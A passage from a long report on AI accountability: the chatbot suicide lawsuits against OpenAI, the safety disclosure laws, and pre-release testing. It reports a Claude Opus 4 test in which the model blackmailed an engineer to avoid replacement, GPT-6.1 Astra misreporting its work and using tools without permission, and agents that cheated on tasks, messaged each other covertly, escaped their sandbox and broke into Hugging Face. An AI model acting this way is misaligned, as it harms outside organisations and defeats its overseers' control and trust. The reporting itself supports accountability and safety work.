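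OpenAI also published the most telling test result in the case, in a system card of August 7, 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The harder test may have differed in other ways too, so longer conversations may not explain the whole drop. But Adam's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months, and OpenAI published the lower score almost 15 months after it released GPT-4o and four months after he died. It put the score among the results for a new model, GPT-5, where a parent was unlikely to look.

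On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. ChatGPT might first suggest a suicide hotline, then much later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. The Raines' lawyers treat the timing as proof that the suit forced the admission, but OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time", and it might have published the post anyway. The statement concerns every user who has long conversations, a wider problem than any family could have shown from one account.

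Discovery had added little to the public record by December 2026. It could show whether anyone at OpenAI saw warnings about Adam, why the company changed its rules, and when it learned that long conversations were a problem. *Raine* is now one of a group of coordinated cases in San Francisco in which OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

### About a million users a week

In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published an estimate that no plaintiff could have made: about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had reported more than 700 million weekly users that August, which would mean over a million people in the first group and almost half a million in the second.

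By these figures, if ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to just 1% of the users with signs of suicidal planning, that would affect more than 10,000 people a week. The figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed any of the people counted. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversations helpful. The figures also depend on OpenAI's own methods for detecting something rare, so a small rate of false alarms could distort them considerably.

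OpenAI published the estimate voluntarily while facing a lawsuit and considerable press attention. A company under less pressure might not have published it.

### Warnings that OpenAI allegedly had

Finding out what happened is much harder when the victim was not the user. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 9 as *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman in San Francisco alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. She says he then used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. She had no access to his chats. She learned of his dealings with OpenAI because he had secretly copied her on his emails to the company.

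Those emails indicate that OpenAI closed his account on August 28, 2025, for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and rejected his appeal the same day. A day later it apologised and restored the account. Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed a classifier for that category. They infer from its existence that such content must be widespread on ChatGPT, but a company would have good reason to screen for it even if it were rare. The emails don't show what he wrote to trigger the flag. If Doe is right that a member of the safety team overruled it, the case offers a rare look at what happens after an automated system flags an account.

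Doe reported the man to OpenAI in November 2025. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says it never followed up. Police arrested him in January on charges that included making bomb threats. In April a court ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time, and Doe sued the next day.

Four days later, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). By OpenAI's account, it first heard about the matter on April 8 and blocked the man's access that same day. That is hard to reconcile with its November reply to Doe, unless OpenAI was referring to the news of his release.

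The order required OpenAI to produce the logs within about a week of the suit being filed. Uber's drivers spent years in court over much less sensitive information. But Doe was still in danger, so she could ask for an emergency order, which a family whose child has already died cannot do.

Other plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI had a warning and did too little. Families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Paul Hebert, a user who sued in May, says that OpenAI did not respond to four notices about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer.

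If these claims are true, OpenAI detected the danger fairly quickly, and the problem was that it did not pass the warnings on. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A duty to report every threatening conversation would expose the private thoughts of many people who would never hurt anyone.

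### From one family to 33 coordinated cases

| Date | New litigation against OpenAI |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits in California, four of them over suicides |
| February 2026 | A California judge coordinates 12 cases |
| April 2026 | *Doe* and the Tumbler Ridge suits |
| June 2026 | Florida sues |
| October 2026 | Nine more states sue, and at least six more private suits follow |
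| December 2026 | The coordinated group has grown to 33 cases |

The November suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had withdrawn one update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) singles out the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide. Lawyers soon asked for one judge to handle these seven cases together with *Raine*. Five of the eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

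OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) created Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431 and suspended all the cases until a coordination judge took over. Lawyers still had to discuss any gaps in the documents they had received, but could not ask a judge to order the other side to produce more. The Raines had sued first and presumably had the most to lose from waiting.

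In the longer run, coordinating the cases should help bring OpenAI's conduct to light. Unlike the families who sued GM one by one, the plaintiffs in San Francisco can share documents and witnesses, and their lawyers expect to search terabytes of data. A pattern across dozens of accounts would also be harder to dismiss as one person's misfortune. But one large settlement with confidentiality terms could end many of the cases at once.

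The newer cases cover more kinds of harm. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced two suits in October on behalf of users who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that kept her alive.

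The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The latest plaintiffs include Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib suspected something was wrong as soon as he saw his son's final video, but the family waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined the boy's devices. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that Habib found two philosophical terms for living well 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The terms would not have alarmed a relative who knew only that the boy liked philosophy.

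### States that sue without an injured client

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. State consumer protection laws generally let attorneys general, who are the states' chief legal officers, demand documents and testimony from a company before they sue, and sue over misleading claims without first finding someone who was hurt. They can therefore start investigating on a suspicion, whereas a private lawyer usually needs an injured client and a reason to blame the chatbot.

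*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. Their examples range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice and damaging critical thinking. The states also object to the collection of children's data and cite OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Texas also sued in October, over harmful advice and a chatbot that it calls addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

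The eight suits of October 14 share the same lawyers and many identical passages, so they are only partly independent of each other. So far they rely heavily on information that OpenAI, whistleblowers and earlier plaintiffs had already made public. How much more they reveal will depend on what the states can obtain from OpenAI and whether the states publish it. But the suits are in separate courts, so a judge in Iowa may order the release of documents that a judge in Kansas keeps sealed.

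Some private groups are also trying to sue without an injured user. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not damages. But unlike an attorney general, a private plaintiff under that California law must have lost money or property, so the groups still have to show some loss of their own.

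### Visible harms and late answers

One objection to relying on lawsuits is that they favour harms that are easy to see and sympathise with. The early cases largely support this. Most of the first eight were about deaths, and the families had chats that made OpenAI look bad. Someone who slowly withdrew from friends, or took slightly worse medical advice for a year, would struggle to find a lawyer. Even among the most serious cases, 33 suits are very few compared with the million or so weekly users in OpenAI's estimate. Like Holmen's one conversation, they cannot show how often ChatGPT behaves badly.

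The plaintiffs' best argument is that a striking case can expose a design that affects every user. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents many of the families, blames "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy before safety. If a court agrees, the finding would apply well beyond the people who sued. OpenAI says that the families' quotations leave out context, and that it will keep improving how ChatGPT responds to distress regardless of any lawsuit. Both sides may be right, since a selected transcript can reveal a real fault and still mislead people about how common that fault is or whether it caused a death.

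The states' suits reduce the problem of selection but don't remove it. They include harms that would never support a private claim, but attorneys general are usually elected, and they too have reason to prefer cases about children.

The second objection is that a lawsuit comes after the harm, as it did for Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. The Raines reply that they want a court to order safeguards for other children as well as award damages. Publicity may also warn other families. Charbel Habib says his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

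But Mathias Habib died eight months after the Raines sued. His family had never worried about ChatGPT, so either they had not heard about the earlier case or it had not seemed relevant to them. The Habibs allege that ChatGPT continued the conversation after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. If they prove that, the changes OpenAI made after the first suits were not enough. A test of long conversations in 2024 could have found the weakness before any of these families knew about it. OpenAI had a testing programme at the time, but whatever it found, the public did not see a multi-turn score for GPT-4o until August 2025.

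### The five questions

1. **Who noticed first?** Garcia and the Raines learned how the chatbots had behaved after their sons had died. Doe noticed because she was the target. OpenAI's automated systems allegedly raised the first alarm in her case and before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.
2. **How long did it take?** OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The public learned 15 months later, through the Raines' suit and OpenAI's post of the same day, that its safeguards could fail in long conversations. When OpenAI itself learned this is one of the things discovery may settle.
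3. **Who attributed the behaviour?** The chats identify the system and its maker beyond much doubt. Whether a chatbot caused a particular death is a question for a jury, and neither *Garcia* nor *Raine* had produced a verdict by early December 2026.
4. **What became public?** The families published parts of the chats, and OpenAI published its statement about long conversations and its estimate of users in distress. The *Garcia* settlement is confidential. OpenAI's internal records on Adam Raine, if it has any, had not come out.
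5. **What changed?** OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November, while Garcia's case was still open. Neither company was acting on a court's final judgment, and other pressures, including questions from lawmakers, probably played a part.

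## Safety testing and disclosure before release

Most of the families who sued over chatbots learned only after a death how the models could behave. The developers might have warned them by testing the models before release and publishing the results. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to disclose some of their test results by the day of release, and the EU has similar rules. Both sets of rules grew out of developers' voluntary promises.

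### From the Seoul summit to company frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy, they promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

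The commitments let a company withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It would still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. It could also change its approach, as long as it announced the change and gave reasons.

Twelve developers have since published frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both had first versions in 2023, before the summit. A typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and specifies which safeguards must be in place if a model crosses one. The developer tests new models against these thresholds and reports each model's results in a system card. Publishing such a card has become common practice, according to the *International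 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

A company that broke its Seoul commitments faced no legal penalty. Under California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, the largest developers must publish a framework and comply with it or face a legal penalty. But they still choose their own thresholds and tests, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of the law codifies what they already claimed to do.

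### What developers must publish, and when

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. The documents go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

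| Document | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with a review at least once a year | Full text to the AI Office, and a public summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk |
| Changes to the framework | Public within 30 days of a material change, with a justification | To the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| Report on each model | Public before or at release | Full report to the AI Office, and a public summary on the same condition as for the framework |

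In California, the report on a model must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this information meets these requirements, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

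A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could then still ask for the missing passages long after the release. This is a useful precaution after the General Motors case, where evidence survived only because salvage yards had kept it.

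SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk keeps far more from being disclosed than the redactions do. It covers only a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't require a developer to publish how often its chatbot falsely accuses people of murder, or how it responds to a suicidal teenager. It also wouldn't cover the rent agent's invented bank confirmations.

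The EU's rules give the regulator more information than they give the public. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows companies to leave out of their public summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under a separate part of the Code, firms that build products on a model can request its technical documentation and should normally get it within 14 days, but the Code only recommends publishing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The firm that built the rent agent could therefore request the underlying model's documentation, but the tenant could not.

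### Behaviour that no victim could have reported

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It then received emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs by threatening to reveal the affair. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share its values.

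Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate therefore doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail someone in a real office, but the test did show that the model could resort to blackmail without anyone asking it to. No real engineer had received a threat, so there was nobody to complain. A month later, Anthropic reported a similar test of 16 models from several developers, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail about as often as Claude Opus 4.

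Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it published the card. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra had a greater effect. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

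Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The dishonesty resembles the rent agent's false log entry. Customers might have taken months to notice it, but OpenAI's testers found it before release.

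SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public about GPT-6.1 Astra, because the duty to publish a report begins when a developer makes a model available to others. The public knows about the model because OpenAI chose to explain its decision to withhold it. A developer that quietly cancelled a model after a bad test would not have to publish a report, even if other companies were about to release models with the same fault.

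Tests can also show what an attacker could do with a model. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards before the company could release such a model.

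A hacked company might notice an intrusion but would rarely know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI knew which model it was testing and published its finding before releasing the model.

### What the checks on GPT-4o missed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Users posted examples within days. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

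OpenAI explained on May 2 that the update had done well in its usual tests and that users in small trials had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test at launch measured flattery, and the company released the update because of the good results. It had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

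This is the strongest example so far of affected people outperforming a test. They needed no legal right, because the evidence was on their screens and millions of them could compare the new ChatGPT with the previous week's version. They would probably have been slower to notice a change that was gradual or appeared only after weeks of conversation. Testers may also miss more in future, because recent models show more signs of detecting tests, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra acknowledges.

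SB 53 would probably not have exposed the flattery either. The flattery was not a catastrophic risk, and it came in an update that OpenAI had considered too subtle to announce. The law requires a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial.

In February 2026, an upgrade to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 led to a dispute over whether Google's existing risk evaluations still applied. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. Google replied that those for Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had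 run further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who writes for the project, suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

### How researchers grade the companies

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier set of promises, which the US government obtained from 2023 onwards. The researchers turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

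A score of zero in this study can mean that a company broke its commitment, or only that it published no proof of keeping it. Companies averaged just 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some may have had good security but kept the details private to avoid helping thieves.

The frameworks commit companies to less than their length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

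Most frameworks scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The GPT-4o update exposed this weakness, which corresponds to the row in the worked example where nobody tests for the fault. Stelling and colleagues also found so many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. They graded what the documents promise, so a company with a low score could still test carefully.

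The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge what companies actually do. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, partly through a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend on how the experts weigh different matters, from military contracts to whistleblowing policies. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold.

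When companies revise their safety frameworks, they often don't disclose all the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and compared the changes with what each company said it had changed. Where a company had published an account of its changes, readers could not have identified 252 of 392 material changes (64%) from it. If a general mention of the type of commitment counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were more likely to omit changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened them.

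One change missing from OpenAI's changelog was the removal of a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", which left only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes but not to list them. Zhu found no drop in unannounced changes after the law took effect, but that comparison rests on only eight revisions. Language models also did much of the work of classifying the changes, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. The overall pattern held when different models repeated part of the work, though they often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

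### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The allegation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to comply with the law. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

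The framework has three tiers for loss of control. A second-tier model can do long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards for these releases assigned the model to a tier for any of the four risks.

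OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI's framework leaves the company some room for argument. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control scale as exploratory. But the framework also states that OpenAI currently estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be, and SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments like these. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary by the day it released GPT-6 Astra, unless it made no assessment, in which case it is hard to see how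 it followed its own framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made the assessment, and only the attorney general can take the matter to court.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability. It argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. In July the project argued that SpaceXAI might have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. A missing report is easy to spot, but challenging a risk rating means arguing about how to interpret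 the developer's own rules.

### Who chooses the tests and the wording

Critics of these duties object that the developer designs the tests, grades them and reports the results. The framework of xAI, as Grok's developer was then called, is an unusually clear example because it set a numerical limit. It ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

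Strict rules can also distort testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said its earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding could force the company to slow down while its competitors continued. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. General Motors faced similar pressure when its own committee decided which defects it had to report.

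Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law, so its voluntary policy is not legally binding. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

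A developer can describe a real improvement in a way that makes it hard to assess. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. A customer who wants to connect it to a bank account would need to know how often it still takes such actions. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and sets no common measure that outsiders could use to compare companies' results.

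Defenders of SB 53 can point out that it makes lying riskier. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers to misrepresent how they follow their frameworks. It also protects employees responsible for these risks if they report violations to the attorney general. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators can later compare published reports with the facts.

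In mid-November 2026 California tested that idea in court, though under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests, after experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July. The allegations are unproven, but if they succeed, a company's assurances about safety will have become evidence against it, which would broadly fit the record argument.

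The threat of a penalty is weaker. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and OpenAI was worth about $730 billion by Gallagher's figure. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The ban on false statements also does not cover a developer that never runs a test, because it has no result to misreport.

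Outside testers can fill part of that gap. The research group Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic changed the model and published the advice in the system card. This is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults before release, but Apollo needed Anthropic to give it access. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but sets no minimum, and OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

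Compulsory audits would go further, but some of the methods they need do not exist yet. Writing about OpenAI's proposal for national rules, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is still no established way to measure loss of control and no body of certified assessors. That is a reason to introduce audits in stages. Outside testers do not need to wait for access, because Apollo Research found serious faults in Claude Opus 4 without a certification system.

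### The five questions

1. **Who noticed first?** Anthropic's testers found the blackmail and OpenAI's found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Users exposed the flattery in GPT-4o, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed a problem before launch.
2. **How long did it take?** The public could read about the blackmail on the day Claude Opus 4 came out, and learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before its planned release. OpenAI recognised the flattery two days after it finished rolling out the update.
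3. **Who attributed the behaviour?** This took no effort, because testers know which model they are running and ChatGPT's users knew whose product had changed. It is much harder to tell how often a model would behave the same way outside a test.
4. **What became public?** Anthropic described the blackmail scenario in detail and gave a rate. OpenAI explained in general terms why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It had published no loss-of-control tier for GPT-6 Astra when the Midas Project made its complaint.
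5. **What changed?** OpenAI kept one model off the market and withdrew the update to another, and after the flattery it promised to block launches over problems of behaviour even when it could not measure them precisely. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 despite the blackmail result.

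## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In 2026, some of developers' pre-release tests and training runs themselves caused harm. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of the closed environments they were supposed to work in and entered or misused other organisations' systems. The affected persons are mostly those organisations, which had no part in the tests.

The affected organisations found out in different ways. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught an intruder and announced the break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. RubyGems, which distributes software, fought off an attack in May, and independent researchers traced it to OpenAI in September. A false murder tip sat in the Philadelphia police's spam for about two months before Anthropic reported that its model had sent it.

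### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some of those may be impossible.

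Agents that got stuck on such tasks tried to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages and then a way onto the internet. Over the weekend of July 11 they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, read some internal data and copied four private code repositories. No person had told them to do any of this. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

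The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training tries to get around its internet block and fails | |
| May 12–13 | Agents start leaving each other messages | |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and at about this time an internal team sees some of the activity | |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | |
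| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and responders find that agents have taken over an internal service | |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | |
| July 11–13 | | Agents enter the company's main systems, and Hugging Face cuts them off on July 13 |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intruder has reached OpenAI's data | |
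| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | Hugging Face's evidence matches OpenAI's |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | |

Published accounts give slightly different dates, mostly because they describe different events. Some put OpenAI's discovery on July 19, when the alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, but nobody there linked it to Hugging Face until the next day. Dates for the start of the attack vary in the same way. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's findings, the company's first recovered trace of the agents dates from the early hours of July 9, two days before they entered its main systems.

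The accounts conflict over when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in early August. OpenAI's written report dates it to July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement. The report is later and more precise, so July 17 is probably right.

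Reports differ on which law enforcement agency Hugging Face contacted before it knew the source. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) mentions the local police, while The Decoder mentions the FBI. The company may well have contacted both.

### How the two companies made the connection

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. For three days the two companies were in contact without knowing that OpenAI was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

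On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It added that its investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

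Hugging Face therefore had evidence that pointed directly to OpenAI. It is unclear when its staff found the server name, or whether anyone recognised it as OpenAI's before the two companies shared information. An outsider might not recognise the name of an internal server, and even someone who did might conclude that a criminal had broken into OpenAI first.

OpenAI would probably have discovered its role without Hugging Face's announcement, because the alert of July 19 came from the agents' attack on OpenAI itself. But the announcement meant that Hugging Face had already done most of its own investigation when OpenAI called, so matching the evidence took only hours. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, although no law required it to, according to Booth.

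### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and others going online when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, responders traced an alert to agents that were using the board and probing the network during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the outage, responders found that agents had gained full control of the service that hosted the board.

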